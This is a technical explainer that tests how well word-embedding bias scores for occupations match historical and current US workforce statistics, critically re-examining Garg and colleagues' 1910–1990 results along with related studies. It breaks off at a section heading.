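# Word-embedding bias scores and historical workforce data: how well they agree and what the agreement shows

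## What is a word-embedding bias score, and what is it compared with?

A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called a vector, computed from the words that appear near it in a body of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Researchers use embeddings to study stereotypes by computing a bias score, which measures how much closer a set of words, often job titles, is to words for one group of people than to words for another. If "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he", its score indicates a stronger association with women.

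An embedding made from old books and newspapers yields bias scores for periods that can no longer be surveyed. It is hard to tell whether these scores accurately reflect what people believed at the time. One common check is to compare them with census figures on who held each job. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) did this for the United States and reported that the two agree. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022) reviewed this and similar work for social psychologists and concluded that embeddings give valid and reliable estimates of bias. Whether the agreement supports that conclusion depends a good deal on what goes into the bias scores and the census figures.

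### From a decade of text to a set of vectors

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, built a separate embedding for each decade to track how words change meaning. Garg and colleagues reused nine of these embeddings, for the 1910s to the 1990s, to measure bias.

The main training method is word2vec, in the variant known as skip-gram with negative sampling. The program runs through a decade's text and, at each word, takes the four words on either side. Every word has two vectors of 300 numbers, one for when it stands at the centre and one for when it is a neighbour. Training adjusts both so that, roughly,

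probability of finding neighbour c near word w ∝ exp(w · c)

where w · c is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). Each time c turns up near w, the program raises w · c a little. It also draws some words at random and lowers their dot products with w, which spares it from computing a probability for the whole vocabulary at every step.

"Nurse" and "midwife" can have similar vectors even if they seldom share a sentence, because the same words surround both. Durrheim and colleagues make this point about synonyms, which writers swap for one another but rarely use side by side. A bias score therefore doesn't count how often "nurse" occurs near "she", and the vectors for those two words can be close even if no one writes that nurses are women.

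Hamilton and colleagues ran the procedure separately on each decade's text, except that word2vec training for a decade started from the finished vectors of the decade before. This makes the embeddings of neighbouring decades slightly more related than their similar text alone would, so the nine embeddings are not fully independent.

The papers differ on which text the embeddings were trained on. Garg and colleagues describe a combined corpus of Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA), while Hamilton and colleagues treat these as two separate datasets, of about 850 billion and 410 million words. The notes to Garg and colleagues' own code, copied at ecosyste.ms' *EmbeddingDynamicStereotypes*, confirm that Garg and colleagues' paper is mistaken and that the embeddings were trained only on COHA.

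The advantage of the smaller corpus, COHA, is that its mix of fiction, magazines, newspapers and non-fiction books stays roughly the same from decade to decade, according to *The 400 million word Corpus of Historical American English (1810–2009)* (2012). A shift in the vectors is therefore less likely to come from, say, an increase in scientific books. But COHA's 410 million words cover twenty decades, an average of about 20 million per decade, and Hamilton's instructions for the code recommend word2vec only for corpora with at least 100 million words per period.

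For smaller corpora, Hamilton recommends singular value decomposition (SVD) instead of word2vec. SVD tabulates how much more often each pair of words occurs together than chance would predict, then compresses the table to 300 numbers per word. Hamilton and colleagues tested both methods on word pairs with a known history, such as "gay" moving towards "homosexual". On COHA, SVD gave the correct direction of movement in 95.8 per cent of cases and word2vec in 87.5 per cent. The shifts were statistically significant in 62.5 per cent of cases with SVD and 50 per cent with word2vec. Garg and colleagues use the word2vec vectors in their main text and repeat the analysis with SVD in an appendix.

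### Computing the score

The score uses a set of words to represent each group. For gender, Garg and colleagues use twenty words for men, such as "he", "son", "father" and "uncle", and twenty for women, such as "she", "daughter", "mother" and "aunt". For ethnicity, they use twenty surnames per group, such as Harris and Nelson for White Americans and Chen and Wong for Asian Americans. They started with surnames that were either common in a group or distinctive of it, then kept those that appeared most often in the historical vectors. This method gave almost the same surnames for Black and White Americans, so the study has no scores for Black Americans. The job words are single words that don't specify a gender, so "fireman" and "mailman" are excluded.

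Garg and colleagues first scale every word's vector to length 1. They then average the vectors of each group's words, giving one vector g₁ for group one and another, g₂, for group two. With w as the vector of a job word, their bias score is the relative norm distance:

relative norm distance = Σ ( ‖w − g₁‖ − ‖w − g₂‖ ), summed over the job words

The double bars mean ordinary straight-line distance. With men as group one and women as group two, a positive score means that the jobs lie closer to the women's words. The paper's verbal summary reverses this, because it subtracts the distance to the men's words from the distance to the women's words and reads a negative result as closeness to men. The paper's formula and charts are consistent with each other. Charts of trends over time show the average per job instead of the sum.

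The arithmetic is easy to see in a toy embedding with two numbers per word. Suppose "he" is (1, 0) and "she" is (0, 1), each standing in for its whole group.

| Job word | Distance to "he" | Distance to "she" | Relative norm distance | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse (0.6, 0.8) | 0.89 | 0.63 | +0.26 | +0.20 |
| engineer (0.96, 0.28) | 0.28 | 1.20 | −0.92 | −0.68 |

"Nurse" falls on the women's side and "engineer" on the men's. Their distance scores average −0.33, so the two jobs together lean male. In a real embedding, "he" and "she" lie close together because both occur in sentences about people, so the scores are much smaller. Most jobs in the COHA embeddings score within about 0.1 of zero.

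The table's last column uses the cosine version of the score, which replaces distance with the angle between vectors:

cosine score = Σ ( w · g₂ − w · g₁ )

For vectors of length 1 the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so "nurse" gets 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Garg and colleagues found that the choice hardly matters. Across job words in the 1990s embedding, the two versions correlate at .997 for gender and .991 for Asian versus White surnames. Some algebra shows why. If one squares the distances, the difference for a single job becomes

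‖w − g₁‖² − ‖w − g₂‖² = 2(w · g₂ − w · g₁) + ‖g₁‖² − ‖g₂‖²

which is twice the cosine score plus a term that is the same for every job. That extra term is zero in the toy example. It need not be zero in practice, because an average of several unit vectors is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way, and one group's words may be more scattered than the other's. Correlations ignore a constant of this kind. So the two versions can rank jobs almost identically and still disagree somewhat about where the neutral point lies.

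The other widely used measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that times how quickly people pair concepts. WEAT compares two sets of target words, X and Y (say, technical and caring jobs), by their closeness to two sets of attribute words, A and B (say, men's and women's words). For one word, the association is

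s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

and the size of the effect is

d = ( average of s over X − average of s over Y ) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

In the toy example, with men's words as A, s is 0.68 for "engineer" and −0.20 for "nurse", a gap of 0.88 before dividing by the spread. These are the table's cosine scores with the sign flipped, because for unit vectors the average of the cosines equals the dot product with the averaged vector. WEAT differs from the score of Garg and colleagues mainly in that it contrasts two sets of jobs and divides by the spread. To get the p-value, Caliskan and colleagues re-split the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and take the share of splits that give a larger gap than the original split.

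WEAT does not include outside statistics such as workforce shares, so Caliskan and colleagues use a variant, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). WEFAT scores each job by dividing s by the standard deviation of the job's cosines with all the attribute words, then uses regression to relate the scores to a real-world figure. They applied it to 50 occupations and the percentage of women in each, taken from US labour statistics for 2015.

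### Why lining up the decades changes nothing

Two training runs can produce the same pattern of distances in different orientations, much as two people can draw the same map with north pointing in different directions. Comparing the position of "nurse" in 1910 with its position in 1990 is therefore meaningless until the two sets of vectors are aligned. Hamilton and colleagues align them with orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation (or reflection) Q that brings QW as close as possible to W′, where W is one decade's table of vectors and W′ is the next decade's. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026) applies the same method to Sinhala texts from different centuries.

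Bias scores do not need this alignment step, and it cannot affect them. A rotation preserves every dot product, since (Qu) · (Qv) = u · v, so it also preserves every length, distance and cosine. Rotating the toy example by a quarter circle moves "he" to (0, 1), "she" to (−1, 0) and "nurse" to (−0.8, 0.6), but "nurse" is still 0.89 from "he" and 0.63 from "she". Each score compares words within one decade's embedding, and only the finished scores are compared across decades. Faulty alignment therefore cannot explain a trend in the scores. Alignment is also no safeguard for the trend, because it removes none of the other differences between one decade's embedding and the next.

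### The workforce side

The natural comparison for these scores would be a record of past stereotypes, but Garg and colleagues note a "relative dearth" of such data. They use what exists, which is ratings from 1977 and 1990 of how masculine or feminine people found various adjectives, and surveys of Princeton undergraduates about ethnic groups, published in 1933, 1951 and 1969. These concern personality traits instead of jobs, and none comes close to covering nine decades. Caliskan and colleagues had suggested that WEAT might reveal the implicit associations of historic populations, but only "if substantiated through testing and replication". The census has figures for every decade and for dozens of jobs, but it counts workers, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully capture how people associate groups with occupations.

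Their figures come from the Integrated Public Use Microdata Series (IPUMS), a University of Minnesota project that publishes samples of census records that researchers can compare across years. Occupation is one of the hardest items to make comparable because, as IPUMS explains, the Census Bureau has reorganised its list of occupations at almost every census since 1850, most drastically in 1910, 1940, 1980 and 2000. IPUMS therefore converts every year's answers to the 1950 list. That year is near the middle of the series, and most of the samples from before 1940 already used the 1950 codes.

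For later censuses, IPUMS gives each occupation the code that fits the majority, or at least the largest share, of its workers. Of the people classed as archivists and curators in the 1970 census, 60 per cent would have been "miscellaneous social scientists" under the 1960 list and 40 per cent would have been in a residual professional category. IPUMS codes all of them as social scientists. In its description of the variable, *OCC1950*, IPUMS calls the translation "particularly problematic for 1980 onward", a period that includes the last two of the nine decades.

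The group of people who have occupation codes also changes. Before 1940 the census recorded an occupation for anyone "gainfully employed" in the previous year, a vague definition that IPUMS considers especially problematic for women, children and seasonal workers. In 1940 the Bureau switched to work in a particular week. The 1960 and 1970 data include occupations for people who had worked at any time in the past ten years, and from 1980 the limit is five. A woman who left her job in 1963 can still be counted in that occupation in 1970, unless the researcher filters her out.

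Garg and colleagues then matched the 1950 codes to single words by hand, because their embeddings have vectors only for single words. Chemical engineers and electrical engineers both became "engineer", while chemists count towards both "chemist" and "scientist". For each job they computed the percentage difference:

percentage difference = women's percentage − men's percentage

If 90 per cent of workers in a job are women, the figure is 80 per cent (90 − 10). It is 0 for an evenly split job and −80 per cent for one in which 10 per cent are women. The ethnic version divides the difference between two groups' shares by their combined share, which excludes workers from other groups. If 5 per cent of an occupation is Asian and 80 per cent White, the result is (5 − 80) / (5 + 80), or about −88 per cent.

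### Snapshots and trends

Each job has a bias score and a percentage difference for each decade, and these can be compared in two ways. A snapshot comparison uses a single date, with one point per job, giving dozens of points. It shows whether jobs with more women have scores further towards the women's side. A trend comparison averages over all the jobs, with one point per decade, giving nine points for the COHA embeddings. It shows whether the average score rose as the average share of women rose.

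Scores can agree with the workforce data in the snapshots but not in the trend, or the reverse. Suppose a quirk of the 1950s text lowered every job's score by 0.02. The correlation in the 1950s snapshot would not change, but the trend would show a dip unrelated to any change in society. Now suppose someone swapped the scores of "nurse" and "engineer", and of many similar pairs, in every decade. The correlation in each snapshot would drop sharply, while the decade averages would stay the same.

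## Do the scores match who does which job at a single date?

Caliskan and colleagues found a very close match. In an embedding trained on 840 billion words of web pages from Common Crawl, the WEFAT scores of their 50 occupations correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each. They ran the same test on 50 first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jesse, and found a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census.

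Garg and colleagues made a similar comparison with 66 jobs and found a weaker match. The percentage difference for 2015 accounted for half of the variation in the jobs' bias scores in an embedding trained on about 100 billion words from Google News, but for 15 per cent or less in the two other modern embeddings they tried.

### From r to r-squared

The two papers report their results on different scales. Caliskan and colleagues give the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Garg and colleagues give r-squared, the share of the variation in one quantity that the line accounts for. The table gives both because r-squared is closer to 0 than r is, unless r is exactly 0, 1 or −1.

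| Comparison | Text behind the embedding | Jobs | r | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, Caliskan and colleagues | Common Crawl | 50 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Women, Garg and colleagues | Google News | 66 | 0.71 | 0.499 |
| Women, professional jobs only | Google News | 29 | 0.77 | 0.595 |
| Women | Common Crawl | 66 | 0.39 | 0.149 |
| Women | Wikipedia and newswire | 66 | 0.32 | 0.105 |
| Hispanic workers | Google News | 64 | 0.53 | 0.279 |
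| Asian workers | Google News | 64 | 0.25 | 0.065 |

These figures also show how well a job's score can be predicted from the share of its workers who are women. The typical error when predicting from the fitted line is √(1 − r²) times the typical error when guessing the average score for every job. That ratio is 44 per cent for Caliskan and colleagues' result, 71 per cent for Google News and 95 per cent for Wikipedia. Knowing the share of women in a job therefore helps very little in predicting its score in the Wikipedia embedding.

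All of these correlations are still statistically significant. The p-value is 0.001 for Common Crawl and 0.008 for Wikipedia, so unrelated quantities would rarely produce correlations this strong by chance. This is good evidence that some relation exists, but not that it is close. Garg and colleagues present the Common Crawl and Wikipedia results in their main text as further validation and report the r-squared values only in the appendix. The fits for single decades of the COHA embeddings, between 0.12 and 0.29, are closer to the low Common Crawl and Wikipedia values than to the Google News value.

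### Why the same web text gives 0.81 and 0.149

Both papers used Common Crawl vectors made with GloVe, which trains on counts of how often words occur near each other. GloVe's developers offer two Common Crawl sets, and Garg and colleagues do not specify which one they used. At least three differences between the papers could contribute to the gap between 0.81 and 0.149.

The job lists differ. Caliskan and colleagues started from the categories in the labour statistics, replaced multi-word names with one broader word ("chemical engineer" became "engineer"), and dropped the occupations they couldn't shorten this way. Many of the remaining jobs are held mostly by men, such as plumber, electrician and machinist, or mostly by women, such as receptionist, hairdresser and hygienist. Garg and colleagues' list has more words with other common uses, including "official", "guard", "pilot" and "retired".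 An embedding has one vector per word, which blends all of the word's uses.

Caliskan and colleagues also used different group words from Garg and colleagues. They used eight for each gender, while Garg and colleagues used twenty, adding plurals and words for relatives such as "nieces" and "uncles". Garg and colleagues' women's list also contains "femen", apparently a mistake for "females". If the embedding has a vector for a rare word like this, it counts as much as "she", because Garg and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 before averaging.

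Finally, WEFAT divides each job's score by the spread of its cosines with the gender words, so a small but consistent lean can score as high as a large one, whereas Garg and colleagues' score reflects the size of the lean. Suppose "plumber" has a cosine of 0.30 with every men's word and 0.20 with every women's word. The difference is 0.10 and the spread is 0.05, so the WEFAT score is 2 towards men. A job with cosines of 0.21 and 0.20 also scores 2, because its difference is 0.01 and its spread is 0.005. WEFAT scores cannot go much beyond 2 in either direction.

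Neither paper uses the other's word lists, so it is unclear how much each difference matters. Caliskan and colleagues repeated their tests with the Google News embedding, and the jobs' gender scores correlated at 0.88 with those from Common Crawl. Changing the embedding therefore makes little difference, at least with their jobs and formula. My guess is that the word lists account for much of the gap.

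### Where the neutral point lies

Garg and colleagues also claim that in Google News, jobs with equal numbers of men and women have scores near zero, so the score correctly indicates which gender is more common in a job. This doesn't hold for every embedding. The coefficients in their appendix imply that the fitted line crosses zero when the workforce is about 58 per cent women for Google News, 50 per cent for Common Crawl and 27 per cent for Wikipedia.

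On the Wikipedia line, a job in which 40 per cent of workers are women gets a score on the women's side. The crossing points are rough estimates, especially for Wikipedia, where the margin of error runs from roughly 10 to 45 per cent, but that whole range is below 50 per cent. The crossing point may be this low because the men's and women's words are unequally scattered, which shifts every score by the same amount.

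### How a few extreme jobs can carry a correlation

A correlation gives most weight to the points far from the average. For example, suppose eight jobs have nearly even workforces, four with a percentage difference of 10 and four with −10. If two jobs in each group score 0.02 and the other two score −0.02, the correlation among the eight is zero. Adding a job like nursing, with a percentage difference of 90 and a score of 0.10, and a job like carpentry, with −90 and −0.10, raises the correlation to 0.91, although the scores still don't help predict the percentage differences of the other eight jobs.

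The real data are less lopsided than this. Garg and colleagues repeatedly refitted the Google News line to random samples of the jobs and got similar lines, so no single job is producing the result. The fit improved slightly when they used only the 29 professional jobs, which excluded carpenters, mechanics and housekeepers. But that list still includes nurses, librarians and engineers. A more direct check would use only jobs with, say, 30 to 70 per cent women, but neither paper reports one.

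The jobs furthest from the fitted line include nurse, librarian and housekeeper, which score even further towards women than their workforces predict, and mechanic and carpenter, which score further towards men. "Secretary" deviates from the line towards men more than any other job, even though most secretaries are women, probably because news reports often use the word for cabinet members and other senior officials.

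### Surnames as a stand-in for ethnicity

For ethnic groups, Garg and colleagues compared Google News scores with the 2010 census and found weaker fits than for gender. The share of Hispanic workers accounts for 28 per cent of the variation in scores across 64 jobs, and the share of Asian workers for under 7 per cent. The p-value for Asian workers is 0.041, so unrelated quantities would produce a correlation this strong about once in 24 tries.

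Part of the weakness may come from the workforce figures. Asian workers were a small minority in nearly every job, so the percentage differences are bunched between about −100 and −60. Those for Hispanic workers range from about −90 to −20. A few extreme jobs can create a high correlation, so a real relation can be hidden when there are none.

The surnames also cause problems. Garg and colleagues took each group's 50 most distinctive and 50 most common surnames and kept the 20 most frequent in the COHA embeddings. The resulting "Asian" list is mostly Chinese, with a few Korean and South Asian names such as Kim, Shah and Singh. It has no common Japanese surname and lacks Nguyen, the most common Vietnamese one, perhaps because choosing by frequency in COHA favours names that were already common in older texts. The census figures cover all Asian workers, so scores based on these surnames are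 unlikely to reflect the high Asian share of a job with many Vietnamese or Filipino workers.

The people in the news also differ from the people in the census. The jobs closest to Asian surnames in Google News include professor, physicist and scientist, which Garg and colleagues interpret as the "model minority" stereotype of Asian Americans as high achievers. But "official" and "secretary" are also near the top, and these may well come from reports about politicians in China, who are not part of the American workforce.

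The surname method gave no usable list for Black Americans because so many of their surnames are also common among White Americans. Williams and Jackson, for instance, are both on the White list. This overlap also affects the scores that Garg and colleagues report, because text about Black people named Williams or Jackson helps shape the vectors that represent White Americans, while the census figures used for comparison count only White workers.

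First names would separate the groups better, but they are rarer. In one test of pleasant and unpleasant associations, Caliskan and colleagues dropped 18 of 50 African American first names because they were too infrequent even in Common Crawl. The problem would be far worse in the COHA embeddings, which are trained on only about 20 million words per decade.

### Sorting 143 jobs by gender, race and class

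Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, include Black Americans by using descriptive words such as "Black" and "African" instead of names. This has its own drawback, since "black" and "white" are also colours. Their method, Flexible Intersectional Stereotype Extraction (FISE), is meant for combinations of identities, such as Black women or rich men. It scores each job on two scales, for example men versus women and White versus Black, and uses both scores to place it in one of four quadrants.

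They applied FISE to 143 occupations in the Common Crawl embedding that Caliskan and colleagues had used, and used 2022 labour statistics to classify the same occupations. An occupation counted as female if most of its workers were women, as White if the White share exceeded the Black share by more than 50 percentage points, and as rich if its earnings were above the median.

Charlesworth and colleagues first compared the share of jobs in each quadrant. The quadrant for White men held the most jobs in both sources, 48 per cent in the labour statistics and 59 per cent in the embedding. The quadrant for Black women held the fewest, 5 and 9 per cent. For White women the figures were 37 and 20 per cent. The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), which Charlesworth and colleagues treat as a sign of accuracy. That reading is generous, because the p-value is close to the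 usual threshold of 0.05 and the gap for White women is large. The totals could also agree perfectly even if every quadrant contained the wrong jobs.

The more demanding test is whether each job lands in the right quadrant. This happened for 57 per cent of jobs on gender and race, 47 per cent on gender and class, and 51 per cent on race and class. Charlesworth and colleagues conclude that these rates are no better than chance, but their test statistics correspond to a chance level of 50 per cent, which would suit a choice between two options. Here there are four. If one dealt out the embedding's labels at random, keeping the number in each quadrant, the expected agreement on gender and race would be

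0.48 × 0.59 + 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.37 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.09 ≈ 0.37

where each product multiplies a quadrant's share in the labour statistics by its share in the embedding. The same sum gives 27 per cent for gender and class and 37 per cent for race and class. The embedding did clearly better than this in all three cases, so the result is more favourable to FISE than the paper suggests. It still means that about half of the jobs were in the wrong quadrant.

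The hit rate rose to about 70 per cent when Charlesworth and colleagues kept only jobs with a clear majority, such as those with under 30 or over 70 per cent women. Judging from the test statistics, these comparisons used only 42, 33 and 27 jobs. The improvement fits the worry about extreme jobs, since the scores are better at separating nurses from carpenters than at placing the jobs in between.

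The scores seem to match the workforce data roughly, with a tilt towards men. In the study by Charlesworth and colleagues, 42 per cent of the occupations had mostly female workforces, but only 29 per cent were on the women's side in the embedding. Their examples of errors on mixed jobs included judge, analyst, accountant and bartender, which all fell in the White male quadrant although women made up 55 to 59 per cent of their workforces. Charlesworth and colleagues see such errors as an accurate reflection of an ambiguous reality, but if so, one would expect mixed jobs to score near zero and to err about equally in both directions.

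### Language models and current labour statistics

Bias scores are not percentages, so a high correlation with workforce data does not show whether they reflect the gender differences between jobs accurately or exaggerate them. Newer language models that generate text allow a more direct comparison. Researchers can ask a model to describe many workers in a job, then compare the share who are women with the share in labour statistics.

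van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, did this with more than 1.5 million profiles in 41 US occupations, written by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. To separate exaggeration from a general shift, they fitted an equation that in simplified form is

log( m / (1 − m) ) = α + β · log( b / (1 − b) )

where b is a group's share of the real workforce and m is its share of the profiles. If α is 0 and β is 1, the two shares match. A β above 1 means exaggeration. With β at 2, an occupation with 80 per cent women becomes one with 94 per cent, and 20 per cent becomes 6. A positive α raises the group's share in every occupation. Neither kind of distortion need lower the correlation by much, because the occupations stay in the same order.

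Van der Linden and colleagues found that all four models exaggerated gender imbalances, mostly giving each occupation a single dominant gender. For race, they found large shifts as well as exaggeration. On average, the White share was 31 percentage points below the labour statistics and the Black share 9 points below, while the Hispanic share was 17 points above and the Asian share 12 points above. Nearly all the housekeepers in the generated profiles were Hispanic. All the profiles came from one prompt, so different wording might change the figures.

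In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) examined when such distortions arise during training. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions. The base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it on example responses, on pairs of better and worse answers, and on tasks with checkable solutions. Using the base model and the version from after each of these three stages, the researchers generated stories about people in 15 occupations without specifying a gender, 9,600 in all. They compared the share of women in the stories with the 2025 labour statistics.

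Women were overrepresented in the stories for all but the most male-dominated occupations, and increasingly so as training went on. The odds that a story was about a woman were 2.31 times those of the base model after the first additional training stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model's stories about a job were evenly split between women and men, 76 per cent would be about women after the third stage. This shift towards women changed the order of the occupations little, with secretaries and nurses most often women and carpenters and mechanics least often.

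The size of the first step is uncertain because the base model needed a differently worded prompt. The later increases don't have this problem, but their margins of error overlap. Gadhia and colleagues also checked whether the example responses could explain the shift. Words for women were only 7.7 per cent more frequent than words for men in those responses, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. So a model's output can move away from the workforce figures in a direction that simple counts of its training text would not predict.

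Image generators seem to lean the other way. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) compared generated images with US labour data, using software from Aymara, Contreras's own company. Men were overrepresented in all three groups of jobs. They appeared in 93.0 per cent of images for stereotypically male jobs but made up 81.1 per cent of the workers. The figures were 22.5 and 17.0 per cent for stereotypically female jobs, and 68.3 and 49.8 per cent for the remaining jobs. Contreras describes the overall result as amplified stereotypes, but this holds only for the stereotypically male jobs. For the stereotypically female jobs, the images were less stereotyped than the workforce.

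Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, compared ages instead of job shares. US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce, but women looked younger than men in large collections of online images. When compared by industry, the gender and age patterns in Google Images and the census had a correlation of only 0.13. This was highly statistically significant because there were so many data points, but it corresponds to an r-squared of under 0.02. In production and service work, women were older than men in the census but looked younger in the images.

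Guilbeault and colleagues found the same association in nine language models. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, social categories more strongly linked with men were also more strongly linked with old age, with a correlation of 0.87 across almost 3,500 categories. Nature Asia (2025) reports that when the researchers had ChatGPT write about 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations, the women in them were on average 1.6 years younger than the men. These results are a case of distortion, in which text and images contain a strong, consistent pattern that the workforce lacks.

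## Did the scores move with the American workforce between 1910 and 1990?

Garg and colleagues conclude that the scores did move with the workforce. They report detailed results for a snapshot comparison in each decade, made with the COHA embeddings. For the trend comparison they give only charts, and neither the paper nor its appendix reports a correlation or a test of how well the two lines match. The case for the trend therefore relies on the job-by-job results and on the argument that a given score means the same thing in every decade.

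### Nine decades, nine fitted lines

For each decade, Garg and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a job's score from its percentage difference. The first three columns of figures below come from their appendix. The last two are calculated from the prediction errors they report.

| Decade | r² | Score on the line for an evenly split job | Rise in score per 100 points of percentage difference | Typical distance of a job from the line | Extra squared error when using the other decades' line |
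|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910s | 0.233 | −0.042 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 2% |
| 1920s | 0.224 | −0.045 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 7% |
| 1930s | 0.287 | −0.031 | 0.029 | 0.025 | 4% |
| 1940s | 0.205 | −0.036 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 1% |
| 1950s | 0.210 | −0.049 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 17% |
| 1960s | 0.282 | −0.043 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 7% |
| 1970s | 0.183 | −0.034 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 15% |
| 1980s | 0.257 | −0.034 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 7% |
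| 1990s | 0.123 | −0.028 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 38% |

The relation is statistically significant in every decade, with p-values of 0.003 or less, but it is far from exact. The correlations range from 0.35 in the 1990s to 0.54 in the 1930s. Compared with guessing the average score for every job, knowing the make-up of a job's workforce reduces the typical error in predicting its score by only 16 per cent in the 1930s and 6 per cent in the 1990s.

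The SVD embeddings fit somewhat better, with r-squared between 0.20 in the 1920s and 0.37 in the 1970s. Although IPUMS warns about its occupation codes from 1980 onward, the census data are unlikely to explain the weak word2vec result for the 1990s, because the SVD embeddings have an r-squared of 0.28 for that decade with the same census figures.

In every decade, an evenly split job scores on the men's side. The offset is so large that the line's value for a job held only by women (the sum of the third and fourth columns) is also negative in all nine decades, though only just in the 1930s. Individual jobs can still score on the women's side if they are well above the line, and "nurse" has the most female score in every decade.

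In a November 2017 preprint, Garg and colleagues wrote that each decade's line passes approximately through the origin, so an evenly split job scores about zero. They corrected this in the published paper and described the offset from the origin as a consistent additional bias against women. That is possible, but the offset could also come from unequal scatter in the group words, as it may in the Wikipedia embedding.

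The appendix also gives the correlations between the jobs' scores in different decades, which range from 0.69 to 0.90. Even the scores for the 1910s and the 1990s correlate at 0.72. The 1910s scores therefore account for about half of the variation in the 1990s scores, while the actual composition of the 1990s workforce accounts for an eighth.

Some of this persistence may be an artefact, since word2vec training for each decade started from the previous decade's vectors. But the SVD embeddings have no such link, and their scores for the 1910s and the 1990s still have a correlation of 0.81. Much of a job's score evidently reflects a lasting feature of the word, whether an old stereotype or a second meaning, and does not depend on who held the job at the time.

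### The case for a constant scale

A trend in the average score is only informative if the scale stays fixed. If a thermometer's zero point drifted from one decade to the next, its readings could rise without any warming. Garg and colleagues therefore tried to show that one line fits all nine decades. They pooled 638 pairs of scores and percentage differences, each pair being one occupation in one decade, and fitted

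score = a + b × percentage difference

which gave an r-squared of 0.236. They then added a separate term for each decade, which lets the line move up or down while its slope stays the same:

score = a + b × percentage difference + (term for the decade)

This raised the r-squared to 0.298. Garg and colleagues regard the two models as performing similarly and point out that the nine separate lines resemble the pooled one. The slopes support the resemblance, since no two differ by as much as two standard errors if we treat the decades as independent.

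Their last check is leave-one-out validation. For each decade, they fitted a line to the other eight, used it to predict that decade's scores, and compared its mean squared error with that of a line fitted to that decade alone. The error is always larger with the line from the other eight decades, but in six of the nine decades the increase is 7 per cent or less.

From this they conclude that "a given bias score corresponds to approximately the same percentage" of women in a job, whatever the decade. The preprint gave the example that a score of −0.05 means about 12 per cent of the workers are women. The published version keeps the claim but drops the example.

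### Does the line stay in place?

The appendix has enough detail to test this claim further. The results below are calculated from its tables, and Garg and colleagues do not report them.

The standard way to compare the two pooled models is an F-test. It divides the improvement per added term by the unexplained variation per remaining observation:

F = [ (0.298 − 0.236) / 8 ] / [ (1 − 0.298) / 628 ] ≈ 6.9

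If the line stayed in the same place from decade to decade, F would usually be near 1, and a value this high would occur less than once in a million tries. The test counts eight added terms, not nine, because the model already has a constant. For the same reason, only the differences between decades are meaningful, so the p-values printed beside the individual terms are not informative.

The differences are large as well as significant. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, the decade term rises by 0.0228, which is how much a job's score would rise with no change in its workforce. On the charts, the scale for the average percentage difference runs from −70 to −30, so the average rose by about 40 points at most, or from 15 to 35 per cent women. At the fitted slope of 0.000236 per point, a 40-point rise adds about 0.009 to the score. According to this model, then, changes in the share of women account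 for only about 30 per cent of the rise in the average score, and the decade term accounts for the other 70 per cent or so. The SVD embeddings give almost the same result, with a rise of 0.0239 from the decade term and 0.012 from the 40 points.

The same score can correspond to different shares of women workers in different decades. In the preprint's example, a score of −0.05 on the line for the 1950s corresponds to a job in which about 48 per cent of workers are women, while the same score on the line for the 1990s corresponds to a job with no women.

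Leave-one-out validation did not expose such a shift because the squared errors for single jobs consist mostly of scatter, and a misplaced line adds little to them. A typical job lies 0.02 to 0.03 from the line. This is about as much as the line changes over 100 points of percentage difference, the gap between a job with 25 per cent women and one with 75 per cent. In an average over some 70 jobs, the scatter largely cancels out, but the error from the misplaced line remains.

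The shift can also be estimated from the errors. Using the other decades' line adds 0.00011 to the mean squared error in the 1950s and 0.00017 in the 1990s. The square roots of these increases, 0.010 and 0.013, are roughly how far off the line is in each decade. The line is too high for the 1950s and too low for the 1990s, so the shift is the sum of the two, 0.023, the same as before.

For the 1990s, the borrowed line predicts scores less accurately than guessing the decade's average score for every job. Its mean squared error is 0.00061, compared with 0.00050 for the guess. The comparison is a little unfair because the guess uses the true 1990s average and the borrowed line does not. It still matters, because that average is what a trend chart plots.

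There is also less evidence behind the pooled line than 638 observations suggest, since the pairs are about 70 occupations measured again and again. A word like "secretary" that lies far from the line in one decade tends to lie far from it in the others. The usual correction divides the number of observations by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of measurements per job and ρ is the correlation between a job's distances from the line in different decades. Garg and colleagues don't report ρ, but the scores themselves correlate at 0.78 on average, so 0.75 is a reasonable guess. With nine measurements per job the divisor is 7, which leaves the equivalent of about 90 independent observations. The slope remains clearly significant, with a t-value of about 5 instead of 14.

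The case against a constant scale holds even though the same jobs were measured repeatedly. The decade terms mostly compare the same jobs at different times, so a job's lasting quirks cancel out. If anything, the F-test understates the evidence that the line moved.

### What the trend charts compare

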